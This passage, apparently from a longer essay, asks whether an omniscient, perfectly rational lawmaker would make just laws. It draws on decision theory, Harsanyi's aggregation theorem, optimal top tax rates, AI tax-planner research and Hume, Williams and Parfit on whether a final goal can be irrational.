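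This reply defeats the simple version of the argument, but *Money-Pump Arguments* describes another version that works against people who look ahead. In the contract example, the dean announces that the professor can pay $20 now to keep the full professorship for good. If he refuses, the dean will offer him the associate post for free, and if he refuses that too, the assistant post for free. The professor works backwards. At the last offer he would take the assistant post, because he prefers it to the full professorship. The middle offer is therefore in effect a choice between associate and assistant, and he would take associate. So refusing to pay means becoming an associate professor, and because he prefers being a full professor with $20 less, he pays to keep a contract he already has.

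Foresight doesn't help him, which matters because an omniscient lawmaker would know about every offer in advance. The argument isn't conclusive, though. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that philosophers have disputed both of its steps, that people with cyclic preferences can be exploited and that this makes them irrational. He adds that it doesn't cover every failure of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between a bridge and a tunnel, and between a tunnel and a ferry, but prefer the bridge to the ferry. These preferences are intransitive but not cyclic. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but finds only something that is almost a money pump for continuity.

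Even if all these arguments succeed, they apply only to people with inconsistent preferences. A king who prefers absolute power to limited power, and limited power to none, could be as cruel as he likes without the dean ever getting him to pay for something he could have kept for free.

### What omniscience does to the formula

For an omniscient lawmaker, each bill leads to one outcome with a probability of 1 and to every other outcome with a probability of 0. All but one of the terms in the sum disappear:

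EU(*A*) = 1 × U(*o*<sub>A</sub>) + 0 + 0 + … = U(*o*<sub>A</sub>)

where *o*<sub>A</sub> is the outcome that *A* would actually have. The lawmaker just picks the bill whose outcome it ranks highest. The facts determine which outcome goes with which bill, and the utility function determines everything else.

Omniscience would still end more disagreements than one might expect. Ruth and Omar had the same information but chose differently, because they disagreed about how big a risk to run. If they knew it would rain, there would be no risk to disagree about, and both would take an umbrella (5 beats 0 for Ruth, and 4 beats 2 for Omar). If they knew it would stay dry, both would leave it behind. Some political disputes may be like this, such as those over how cautious to be about a new pesticide. But if Omar enjoyed getting wet, he and Ruth would still disagree about taking an umbrella, even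 if they had a perfect forecast of rain.

Even an omniscient lawmaker could not assign a probability of zero or one to an outcome if there is no truth about whether it would happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that there is no truth about how a coin would have landed if it is never tossed. If the consequences of some laws depend on chance in this way, the lawmaker can know only their odds. Its choice would then depend on its attitude to gambles, which is again a matter of its utility function.

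Jon Elster's *The Possibility of Rational Politics* gives desires the same role. In his account, an action is rational if it is the best way to carry out the agent's desires given his beliefs, if the evidence justifies those beliefs, and if he has collected a sensible amount of evidence. Everything except the desires needs a justification, which ultimately refers back to the desires. Elster takes the desires themselves as given and requires only that they be consistent.

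Elster thinks that uncertainty is the fundamental reason why rationality may be a weak guide to action, and he concludes that justice rather than rationality has to guide the most important policy choices. Without uncertainty, rationality would be a stronger guide, but only to getting what the lawmaker already wants. Some difficulties would also remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four main challenges to expected utility theory: infinite values, goods that people can't compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Knowing everything would eliminate imprecise probabilities and would normally leave no risks to be averse to. But a lawmaker who can't rank a cathedral against a wetland may still be unable to after learning every fact about both.

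In an invented case, a lower speed limit would save 40 lives and add 2 million hours to drivers' travel. Two omniscient lawmakers, Vera and Karl, agree on both figures. The law adds 2,000,000 ÷ 40 = 50,000 hours of travel for each life it saves. Vera votes for it because she values a life at 60,000 hours of travel, while Karl votes against it because he values a life at 30,000.

Instrumental rationality does limit Karl. If he rejects the speed limit but supports a rule about level crossings that takes up 80,000 hours of people's time per life saved, he is making a mistake by his own standards, because he could have saved the same number of lives with less lost time. But he can avoid this mistake by rejecting both. One might also object that 30,000 hours is less than three and a half years, and most people who die on the roads lose far more than that. This is a good reason to think that Karl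 has bad values, but it doesn't show that he has overlooked anything. He knows exactly how long each of the 40 people would have lived, and he gives an hour in traffic more weight relative to an hour of life than Vera does. Someone else might refuse to trade lives for travel time at any exchange rate. And it isn't obvious that a few minutes lost by each of millions of people should together be able to outweigh a death.

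If moral realists are right, there may be a correct answer to how much delay a life is worth. Suppose it is more than 50,000 hours. Vera and Karl then both know this, and Karl knows that the law is good. But the formula uses Karl's own utilities, which need not match the correct ones. The philosopher John Broome instead interprets utilities as measuring how good outcomes objectively are, so that a lawmaker who maximised expected utility would use the correct figure. The mathematics allows this interpretation, but it means that Karl could be perfectly consistent and still fail to maximise utility. Broome also suggests that one thing is better than another if and only if a rational person would prefer it, and "rational" there has to mean more than "consistent".

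### Sen on consistency

The economist Amartya Sen argued that consistency is not enough to make a person rational. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), he imagines someone who always does the exact opposite of what would get him what he wants. This person's choices could be completely consistent with one another, but hardly anyone would call him rational.

Sen also doubted that we can recognise inconsistent choices just by looking at them. In a 1993 paper, he describes a dinner guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. She is being polite by leaving the last apple, though her choices look as if she prefers nothing to an apple on one occasion and an apple to nothing on the other. Adler and colleagues report a similar case from the legal scholar Bruce Chapman. A man offered a large apple or a large orange takes the apple. When there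 is also a small apple on the plate, he takes the orange, because he thinks it is rude to take the bigger of two apples. He breaks a standard condition of consistency, which forbids choosing *x* over *y* from one set of options and *y* over *x* from another, but he doesn't seem irrational.

A defender of the formal theory can say that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different outcomes, so the guest's preferences were consistent all along. This seems right, but if any difference in description makes a different outcome, nobody is ever inconsistent. The professor could say that he doesn't like a full professorship he has bought back when he could have kept it, and his preferences would no longer be cyclic. *Money-Pump Arguments* deals with this by treating two outcomes as the same if and only if it is rationally required to be indifferent between them. The theory then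 depends on a prior judgment about which differences it is rational to care about, so it isn't purely formal.

We needed the rule that forbids the professor from caring whether he could have kept his contract for free in order to test consistency at all, but we can test whether a king is consistent without forbidding him from caring whether a benefit goes to his own clan. Someone who thinks that rationality leads to justice therefore can't use the reason for the first rule to justify the second. Whether the king's preference is irrational on other grounds depends on more than decision theory, and philosophers have disagreed about it at least since Hume argued that reason serves the passions.

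Sen's other complaint, which is more relevant to legislators, was that a single ranking of outcomes lumps together motives that we have reason to keep apart. He suggested in 1977 that we need separate rankings for a person's narrow self-interest, for self-interest including sympathy, and for commitments that may go against both. A landowner might vote for a land tax because the sight of poor tenants upsets him, or because he thinks the tax is fair even though it will make him miserable. The standard theory represents both votes in the same way. It can also represent a landowner with no commitments who votes against the tax.

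### The rational lawmaker in legal theory

Lawyers interpret real statutes by imagining a perfect lawmaker. *On Theoretical Aspects of the Concept of Rational Lawmaker* (Leszczyński, 2022) describes how legal theorists in Poznań developed the idea. In a 1972 textbook, Zygmunt Ziembiński observed that when legal scholars speak of "the lawmaker", they mean a rational lawmaker to whom they attribute certain knowledge and a certain system of evaluations, and rarely any actual person who helped draft the law. They assume that this lawmaker has a purpose for every provision and doesn't issue rules that contradict one another or that nobody could follow.

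Everyone involved knows that real parliaments aren't omniscient or perfectly rational, but the assumption is useful because a judge still has to decide the case. If two sections of a statute seem to conflict, she can look for a reading on which a rational lawmaker could have meant both.

In a later textbook, Ziembiński and Sławomira Wronkowska wrote that the rational lawmaker has coherent knowledge and ordered evaluations, and aims at a state of society that is "optimal according to his assessment and knowledge". The evaluations and the knowledge are separate inputs, like U and P in the formula for expected utility. This definition does not require the evaluations to be good.

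Leszek Nowak made the separation even clearer in 1973. His *rational* lawmaker has knowledge that is free of contradictions and includes its own logical consequences, and has preferences that are transitive and asymmetric (if he prefers law A to law B, he doesn't also prefer B to A). Nowak's *perfect* legislator must also know all the rules of the language of the statutes, have knowledge with the best justification that current science can provide, and base his preferences on a system of morally right judgments. Since Nowak set separate requirements for knowledge and values, he evidently didn't think that good enough knowledge would guarantee good values, although current science is far short of omniscience.

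The Argentine legal philosopher Carlos Santiago Nino listed justice and omniscience separately among the qualities that legal scholars ascribe to the rational legislator. According to Torres Ortega (2026), in *Dogmática jurídica y Derecho penal en Carlos Santiago Nino*, the legislator on Nino's list is just, imperishable, purposeful, omniscient, omnipotent and coherent, among other things, and Nino remarked that these properties suit gods better than real people. Oliveira (2021), in *Dogmática jurídica*, gives a fuller list of twelve attributes, which also separates justice from omniscience and limits omniscience to the facts that the legislator's general rules cover.

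We shouldn't read too much into this, because Nino was describing the habits of legal scholars, who give the legislator an attribute if it helps them interpret statutes. They call the legislator economical so they can assume no provision is redundant, and precise so they can settle on one meaning for a vague word. Calling the legislator just is useful in a similar way. Oliveira quotes an example of Nino's from the old Argentine penal code, which punished taking things by physical violence as robbery, and using threats to make someone hand things over as extortion. A man who threatened his victim with a revolver and then took the wallet himself had committed neither crime on a literal reading. The courts treated the threat as a form of physical violence. A lawyer who assumes a just legislator can say that this must be what the legislator meant, without admitting that anyone has changed the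 law.

Nino disliked this way of arguing because it hides the interpreter's own moral choices. But the lawyers' practice still suggests that they need to assume more than a legislator who knows all the facts. From that assumption alone, they could infer that the legislator knew about men with revolvers, but not that he wanted to punish them.

### The rational and the reasonable

Karl and the king might not be what John Rawls calls reasonable. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he distinguishes being reasonable from being rational. Rational people choose their ends and pursue them intelligently. Their ends don't have to be selfish, because they may care about their families, countries or causes. Reasonable people are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation, and to keep to them if others do too. A farmer who diverts a whole river into his fields may be perfectly rational. But even if he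 gives all the profits to his children, he isn't reasonable, because he couldn't expect the farmers downstream to accept the arrangement as fair.

Rawls thought that the reasonable and the rational belong together, but that we can't derive the reasonable from the rational. If he is right, a lawmaker could be perfectly rational, in his sense, without being reasonable. He didn't prove that this derivation is impossible, and some philosophers have attempted it. His distinction may also explain why the argument from rationality to just laws can seem plausible. In ordinary conversation, "be rational" and "be reasonable" can sound like the same advice, and we would expect a perfectly reasonable lawmaker to try to be fair.

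Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people make a similar distinction. Igor Grossmann's project at the University of Waterloo took its idea of the reasonable partly from legal philosophy, and the university's *Folk Theories of Sound Judgement* mentions Rawls. In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) first asked people to describe rational and reasonable persons. Participants thought of both as calm, thoughtful and intelligent, but they were more likely to call rational people logical and unemotional, and reasonable people honest, kind and fair.

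The researchers then searched more than 5 billion words of English online news from 2010 to 2017 for the 100 nouns that most often follow "rational" and the 100 that most often follow "reasonable". Human coders judged that 33% of the nouns after "rational" were about abstract or individual matters, compared with 6% of those after "reasonable". They judged that 4% of the nouns after "rational" involved a social context or change over time, compared with 40% of those after "reasonable". The team found the same pattern in Spanish, Portuguese and Russian.

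They also ran experiments with economic games. In the Dictator Game, one player has $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Participants expected reasonable people to share 7% to 20% more than rational people, depending on the experiment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do best jointly if both cooperate, but each does better individually by defecting. Participants expected a rational player to cooperate in 190 of 387 predictions, and a reasonable player to cooperate in 303 of 387.

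The words had a smaller effect on what people did themselves. In one experiment with 1,116 participants, some recalled a time when they had acted rationally and others a time when they had acted reasonably, before they all played the Dictator Game. The reasonable group offered $4.28 on average, compared with $3.96 in the rational group, and 9.6% of the reasonable group gave nothing, compared with 14.2% of the rational group.

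These results can't show what rationality requires, because most people could be wrong about that. The participants also use "rational" somewhat differently from decision theorists. They associate it with selfishness, but in decision theory someone who wants to give away all $10 can do so rationally. Still, the results count against defending the argument by claiming that "rational" in its everyday sense already includes being fair, since people seem to have another word for that.

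Grossmann and colleagues also asked participants what kind of agent they would want in games, negotiations, legal disputes and management decisions. Participants tended to prefer a rational agent for themselves and a reasonable one for the other party. Presumably they wanted their own agent to pursue their interests hard and the other party's agent to compromise. When a lawmaker's goals differ from its subjects' goals, the subjects face it as they would another party's agent, and the better it is at pursuing its goals, the more they need it to be reasonable.

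## The weight a lawmaker gives to each citizen

Suppose the lawmaker does care about its subjects and wants each of them to get what they prefer. Most laws help some people at the expense of others, so it still has to decide how much one citizen's gain counts against another's loss. Utilitarians think it should add up everyone's utility and pick the law with the highest total. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk write in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took adding utilities for granted, and that the economist John Harsanyi finally gave compelling arguments for adding them.

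### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published his aggregation theorem in 1955. As Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, explain, it assumes that the citizens' preferences and the lawmaker's preferences all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes that if every citizen is indifferent between two options, the lawmaker is indifferent too (economists call this condition Pareto Indifference). It follows that the lawmaker's utility is a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities:

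W = *a*<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>U<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub>

Here U<sub>1</sub> is the first citizen's utility, *a*<sub>1</sub> is the weight the lawmaker gives it, and so on for all *n* citizens.

An example with two citizens shows roughly why this is true. A road bill would give Ann a utility of 10 and Ben 0, a rail bill would give Ann 0 and Ben 10, and a bus bill would give them 5 each. Tossing a coin between road and rail gives each of them an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and the bus bill, and the lawmaker must be too. Because the lawmaker also maximises expected utility, it values the coin toss exactly halfway between the road and rail bills, so it must value the bus bill the same. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture of bills, and only a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities fits all of them.

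This means the lawmaker can't prefer the bus bill for sharing the benefits equally. If it thinks road and rail are equally good, it has to think the bus is no better than either. People who find this hard to accept can reject the assumption that the lawmaker's preferences satisfy the axioms. For example, a general who has to send either Ann or Ben to the front, and doesn't mind which, might still prefer to toss a coin because it is fairer. This preference breaks the independence axiom but doesn't seem stupid.

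An omniscient lawmaker rarely faces a gamble, but the theorem requires only that the lawmaker have consistent preferences between gambles. Without such preferences, the lawmaker could rank laws another way, such as by how well the worst-off citizen does.

### What the Pareto conditions add

A lawmaker can satisfy Pareto Indifference without being kind. A lawmaker who hates everyone and gives each citizen a weight of −1 is still indifferent whenever all the citizens are, and so satisfies the theorem's assumptions. A lawmaker who gives half the citizens a weight of zero also satisfies them.

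To rule these lawmakers out, we need a stronger condition, Strong Pareto. If nobody prefers *y* to *x*, the lawmaker must not prefer *y* either, and if at least one person also prefers *x*, the lawmaker must prefer *x*. This makes all the weights positive, assuming that for each citizen there are two options between which only that citizen has a preference. Without this assumption, the weights aren't unique. If twins always had the same utilities, weights of 1 and 1 would give the same results as weights of 3 and −1.

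In an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Harsanyi calls his Pareto axiom "a very weak and hardly objectionable moral postulate". The axiom is hard to object to, but it is still a moral postulate, and Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) describe it as ethically loaded. A pharaoh who builds a pyramid when all his subjects would prefer a granary violates it, but his preferences can still satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness and transitivity.

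Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that even this postulate can conflict with individual rights. If each person has the right to decide what to read, people may end up with an outcome that everyone would have preferred to avoid. The legal scholar Howard Chang replies that the conflict disappears if people can give up their rights by agreement.

### Equal weights

Positive weights can be very unequal. A king who gives each member of his clan a weight of 1 and everybody else a weight of 0.001 satisfies Strong Pareto, because he supports any law that helps someone and harms nobody. But he would also support a law that ruins a stranger to give his cousin a small benefit.

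Harsanyi gets equal weights by adding a fourth axiom, symmetry, which requires the lawmaker to treat individuals equally. His earlier argument, from 1953, is now known as the impartial observer theorem. In it, an observer imagines having an equal chance of being any member of society, with that person's tastes and circumstances. An observer who maximises expected utility will choose the society with the highest average utility.

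Both arguments assume impartiality, and a king who knows he is the king can choose not to be impartial. Harsanyi doesn't call this irrational. He distinguishes a person's moral preferences, which give everybody's interests the same weight, from the personal preferences that guide everyday behaviour, and he says that moral preferences may have little influence on what people do.

### Ninety people against ten

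In an invented country, 90 people belong to group A and 10 to group B. If the law treats them equally, everyone has a utility of 5. If it forces B to work for A, each member of A gets 6 and each member of B gets −10. Let the weight of each person in A be 1 and the weight of each person in B be *w*. The totals are then:

- Equal treatment: 90 × 5 + *w* × 10 × 5 = 450 + 50*w*
- Forced labour: 90 × 6 − *w* × 10 × 10 = 540 − 100*w*

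Equal treatment scores higher if *w* is more than 0.6, and the two laws tie at exactly 0.6. A lawmaker that gives B a weight of 0.5 therefore prefers forced labour, by 490 to 475, even though it may know everything about the labourers' lives and has added up correctly.

This lawmaker can go wrong even when giving B equal weight. At equal weights, equal treatment wins by 500 to 440, but if the forced labour were less brutal and left each member of B with −2, it would win by 520 to 500. Equal treatment would then win only if B's weight were above about 1.29.

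The sizes of the groups also matter. In the brutal version, each member of A gains 1 and each member of B loses 15, so a lawmaker who gives every citizen equal weight chooses forced labour if A outnumbers B by more than 15 to 1. With 94 people in A and 6 in B, the gains total 94 and the losses total 90.

Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, applies the same reasoning to persecution. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that it finds even knowing about a minority very disagreeable, and pointed out that a utilitarian might then favour removing the minority. Hare replied that such cases are fanciful, because no real Nazis hated Jews intensely enough to outweigh the suffering they caused. But as Chang says, the hatred doesn't have to be especially intense, because at any given intensity, a high enough ratio of persecutors to victims makes the sum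 favour persecution.

Hare also thought that ordinary moral principles are for practical use, often under stress, and that we shouldn't expect them to fit very unusual cases. This is a sensible defence of a human legislator who refuses to consider forced labour, whatever its effect on total utility. But Hare contrasts ordinary thinking with "leisured moral thought in completely adequate knowledge of the facts", which an omniscient lawmaker already has, so the defence doesn't help much in its case. If utilitarianism is correct, this lawmaker should simply pass the laws that produce the most total utility.

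Chang proposes leaving racist and malicious preferences out of the calculation. That deals with Williams's majority, but it doesn't change the forced-labour example if the people in A have nothing against B and simply enjoy having their houses cleaned.

Rawls would also object to forced labour at −2. In his theory, equal basic liberties take priority over other advantages, and after that society should favour its worst-off members. He thought Harsanyi's observer gambles with society's most basic institutions, while Harsanyi thought it highly irrational to always focus on the worst case. So even people who agree that the lawmaker should be impartial disagree about what impartiality involves.

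Sen also raises an objection that applies to any set of weights. In one of his examples, a government makes a poor person better off by redistributing a rich person's money. In another, it makes the poor person equally better off by letting him torture the rich person, whose utility is the same as in the first case. Both policies therefore produce the same weighted sum of utilities, so that sum can't be used to choose between them.

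A utilitarian can answer that real forced labour always harms its victims more than the −2 in the example, which may well be true. But anyone who thinks that law would be unjust has to deny that justice consists in maximising an equally weighted sum. Equal weighting is one theory of what people are owed, and a lawmaker could reject it without being irrational or misinformed.

### The Sen–Weymark objection

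All these sums rely on the numbers measuring how well people's lives are going. Sen and the economist John Weymark deny that Harsanyi was entitled to assume this. The utilities in his theorem come from people's preferences between gambles and need not be proportional to well-being.

For example, suppose Ann's and Ben's utilities, calculated from their attitudes to gambles, are the cube roots of their well-being. One law gives Ann a well-being of 27 and Ben 1. Another gives them 8 each. Their utilities are 3 and 1 under the first law and 2 and 2 under the second, so a lawmaker who weights the utilities equally is indifferent between the laws. But total well-being is 28 under the first law and 16 under the second, so a utilitarian who cares about total well-being would prefer the first. The theorem is still mathematically correct, but the lawmaker it describes need not be a utilitarian in the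 traditional sense.

Sen also pointed out that the weights depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Halving all of Ben's utilities changes none of his preferences, but the lawmaker then has to double his weight to keep its ranking the same. In the original forced-labour example, halving B's numbers to 2.5 and −5 would raise the critical weight from 0.6 to 1.2. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until we know what counts as the same benefit to two people.

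Harsanyi replied that people's attitudes to gambles are evidence of how much they care about things. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, winning must matter to him at least a thousand times as much as losing the $5, perhaps because he badly needs a deposit for a car. Someone who risks her life to escape a despotic government and go to university evidently wants an education very much. Ng (1999) goes further and argues that the two kinds of utility are the same, apart from where the zero is.

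Harsanyi thought we should compare different people's well-being by imagining ourselves in each person's position, with that person's tastes and upbringing, and assuming that people's basic psychological reactions are otherwise similar. He admitted that nobody can test this assumption directly. If there are facts about how one person's well-being compares with another's, an omniscient lawmaker would know them and would not need the assumption. But the lawmaker could still give Ann's well-being twice as much weight as Ben's.

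### The top rate of tax

Economists use weights like these to recommend real policies. Diamond and Saez (2011), in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, give a formula for the best marginal tax rate on very high incomes, which is the share of each additional dollar that top earners pay in tax:

*t* = (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *a* × *e*)

The terms on the right are:

- *a* describes how incomes are spread out at the top. It is the average income in the top bracket, divided by the amount by which that average exceeds the bracket's threshold. In the US, the top 1% began at about $400,000 and had an average income of about $1.2 million, so *a* = 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5.
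- *e* is the elasticity of reported income. It measures by what percentage top earners' reported income goes up when the share they keep of each additional dollar rises by 1%. Diamond and Saez use 0.25, which is in the middle of the published estimates.
- *g* is the value the lawmaker puts on an additional dollar for a top earner, compared with a dollar of public revenue. If *g* is 0.5, it would give up at most 50 cents of revenue to make a top earner a dollar better off.

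Suppose the rate is 50% and the lawmaker is considering 51%. An average top earner has $800,000 above the threshold, so she would owe another $8,000 if she changed nothing. But she now keeps 49 cents of each additional dollar instead of 50, which is 2% less, so her reported income falls by 0.5%, or $6,000. The treasury loses about $3,000 of tax on that income and gains about $5,000 overall. She is about $8,000 worse off. If *g* is 0.5, the lawmaker counts her loss as $4,000 and raises the rate. If *g* is 0.7, the lawmaker counts it as $5,600 and doesn't. The formula gives the rate at which the treasury's gain equals her weighted loss.

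If *a* is 1.5 and *e* is 0.25, the best rate is 73% when *g* is 0, 57% when *g* is 0.5, and zero when *g* is 1. The lawmaker can get *a* and *e* from the evidence but has to choose *g*.

The facts still make a big difference. Diamond and Saez cite a study that found an elasticity of 0.57 for top earners' taxable income, but only 0.17 for their income before deductions. At *g* = 0, these figures would give top rates of 54% and 80%. If the elasticity is 0.25, a rate above 73% would bring in less money and make top earners worse off, so no lawmaker who gives everybody a positive weight would go higher, and neither would a ruler who taxes for its own gain.

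The combined top rate in the US was about 42.5% when Diamond and Saez wrote. One legislator might defend that rate because he thinks the elasticity is 0.9, although he puts no value on further consumption by the rich. Another might think the elasticity is 0.25 but defend the same rate because she gives that consumption a weight, *g*, of 0.72. If the true elasticity is 0.25, omniscience would lead the first legislator to vote for 73%, while the second would have no reason to change her vote.

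But *g* also depends partly on facts. A dollar probably does less for a millionaire than for a nurse. Diamond and Saez calculate that if the benefit of a dollar is inversely proportional to what a person already consumes, a dollar is worth only 3.9% as much to the average member of the top 1% as to the median family. A lawmaker who weights everyone's utility equally would then have a *g* of about 0.04 and choose a top tax rate of about 72%. An omniscient lawmaker would know how much good each dollar does, if there is a fact about it, but would still have to decide whether a benefit to the millionaire counts as much as an equal benefit to the nurse.

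Diamond and Saez don't think a tax is acceptable just because it maximises a weighted sum. They mention a proposal to tax people by height, which makes sense in the basic models because tall people earn more on average and can't avoid the tax by working less. They reject it because most people think it unfair to tax two people with the same income differently based on their height, a concern the basic models leave out.

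### Computer programs that learn to tax

Between 2020 and 2022, a team led from Salesforce's research group developed the AI Economist, a program that learned to set taxes by trial and error. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated economy in which 4 or 10 artificial workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. The workers learned to maximise their own utility after tax, while a planner learned to set tax rates that maximised the objective the researchers gave it. This was either an average of the workers' utilities that gave more weight to those with lower incomes, or equality multiplied by productivity.

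The planner found similar taxes for both objectives with 4 workers in an open landscape, but different ones with 10. In the 10-worker economy, its rates were lower overall when it maximised equality times productivity. In the 4-worker economy, it beat taxes based on Saez's theory by more than 8% on the first objective and more than 12% on the second. The earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), also tested a learned tax on human participants, and it did about as well on equality and productivity as Saez's tax. Zheng and colleagues warned that their conclusions are not meant for the real world.

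Later researchers changed the planner and the economy but still had to supply the objective. The planner in *ADAGE* (2025) had to maximise households' lifetime welfare, and it beat an economy without taxes by getting people to work less. Someone who cared mainly about output would have called that a failure. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) returned to the economy of wood and stone and scored planners on equality times productivity. A rival planner that tried to increase equality lost so much productivity that it scored lower, but it might have done better under a rule that put more weight on equality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also concludes that the ranking of the AI Economist's taxes depends on the choice of welfare function.

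Newer planners use language models, with mixed results. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports a better social outcome than Saez's taxes, by its own measure. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers with incomes based on US census data. It weighted each worker's utility by 1 divided by income, so someone earning $20,000 counted ten times as much as someone earning $200,000. On this measure, its planner improved on the US tax schedule by 93%, but a schedule based on Saez's method did so by 114%.

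The people who live under a tax could also choose its objective themselves. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems that learn to redistribute money in ways that win votes from human players, and discusses how hard it is to fit one policy to a group whose members want different things. Karten and colleagues let their simulated workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two kept voting each other into office, and the third had about 25% less utility than the other two.

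## Whether a final goal can be irrational

The king who favours his clan is rational by the standards of decision theory, as long as his preferences are consistent. Some philosophers think inconsistency is the only thing that can make a goal irrational. Others think certain goals are irrational even if they are consistent with everything else a person wants. If the goals behind unjust laws are irrational in this way, a perfectly rational lawmaker would not have them.

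### Hume on reason and the passions

The classic argument that reason can't criticise goals comes from Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume thought reason can only discover how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and what causes what. Neither kind of discovery makes people act unless they already care about something. A merchant adds up his debts because he wants to pay them, and if nothing he cared about depended on the total, knowing it would not move him to do anything. Only a contrary motive can oppose a motive, and reason supplies no motives, so it can't oppose one. Hume concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions", where "passions" means desires and emotions.

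Hume also argued that a passion can't conflict with the truth. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but a passion doesn't represent anything. He wrote that when he is angry, his anger no more refers to something else than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does.

Hume allowed that we can loosely call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if it leads us to choose means that won't work. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop longing for it when he learns that it isn't. Strictly speaking, even then only the belief was unreasonable. Hume held that without a false belief, no preference goes against reason, and his most famous example is someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched.

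An omniscient lawmaker can't make either of these mistakes. A king who wants to ban cats because he thinks they spread the plague would stop wanting the ban if he were omniscient. But if he wants to ban them because he hates them, and he already knows everything about them, Hume would not call his goal irrational. Hume even says it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good to one's greater good, so he requires less of a rational person than decision theory does.

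The claim that passions represent nothing is open to doubt. Anger, unlike being five feet tall, is usually directed at someone for something. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that wanting a thing typically involves seeing some feature of it as a reason to get it. On this view, a spiteful minister who wants his rival's bridge to collapse sees the rival's humiliation as counting in favour of the collapse. If it doesn't, the minister's desire seems to contain a mistake. Hume could answer that the mistake is still in a judgment. But this judgment is about what counts in favour of what, and he has not shown that there are no truths of that kind for an omniscient being to know.

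Hume also thought that reason can seem to have goals of its own because some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that we mistake them for reason. If he is right, a legislator who quietly weighs everybody's interests and thinks she is only being rational is in fact being kind. People may expect a perfect reasoner to be just partly because they imagine someone calm, and the calm people they know are often benevolent.

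### Williams on internal reasons

Bernard Williams developed a more generous version of Hume's view in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). In his example, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he believes it is gin, but it is petrol. Williams says the man has no reason to drink it, because his desire depends on a false belief. Williams thought people have a reason to do something only if they could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from the motivations they already have, which include loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as desires. This deliberation can involve imagination. For example, a man who pictures retirement in detail might find that he doesn't want it after all.

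Williams thought there are no "external" reasons, meaning reasons that hold regardless of a person's motivations. His example was Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argued that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts, and that the family's supposed reason can't explain anything Owen does unless it connects with something he cares about.

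In a later essay, Williams considered a man who treats his wife brutally and doesn't care. We can call this man selfish or cruel, but Williams denied that this shows he has a reason to change. Similarly, a tyrant's subjects could truly say that a law is cruel, and the tyrant might still have no reason to repeal it.

A real tyrant usually has some motive that critics can appeal to. He may want historians to admire him, or have a daughter who will live under his laws. An omniscient and perfectly rational tyrant has already taken all of this into account. If he still wants to keep an unjust law, no sound deliberation from his own motivations would lead him to repeal it, so on Williams's view he has no reason to.

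### Pain on future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit thought that some goals are irrational whatever else a person wants. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. If he has to choose between agony next Tuesday and a much milder pain next Wednesday, he chooses the agony. He knows that it will hurt as much as it would on any other day and that he is the one it will hurt. Parfit thought this preference plainly irrational, because a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less. (Nick Bostrom later used the example to argue that an agent could be highly intelligent even if goals like this one are irrational.)

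Parfit made the same point in *On What Matters* (2011) with an example that doesn't depend on the calendar. He thought that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony. But if all reasons come from a person's own motivations, someone who knew exactly what agony was like and didn't mind the prospect would have no reason to avoid it. Parfit concluded that some reasons don't come from a person's own motivations.

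In Parfit's version, the man starts to mind pain as soon as Tuesday arrives, and this change makes him easy to exploit. On Monday he would pay $20 to move an operation from Wednesday, when it would hurt a little, to Tuesday, when it would be agonising. Early on Tuesday he would pay another $20 to move it back. A follower of Hume who thinks preferences should be consistent over time can call him irrational for this without criticising any of his goals.

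Sharon Street, the Humean constructivist, defended the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The philosopher Richard Chappell replied in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). He reports that Street also considers Indy, a man who is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesdays. If we imagine Indy's operation in detail, he stays calm throughout, like a Buddhist monk who detaches himself from the pain of hot coals. He may not really be suffering, in which case his preference is odd but not obviously irrational.

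Chappell objects that Indy may not care about Tuesdays as such. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. His preferences may simply follow how much he suffers. Chappell tests this by having Indy choose whether a machine will make him suffer intensely on Tuesday, while he believes it is Wednesday and so can't detach himself, or moderately on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

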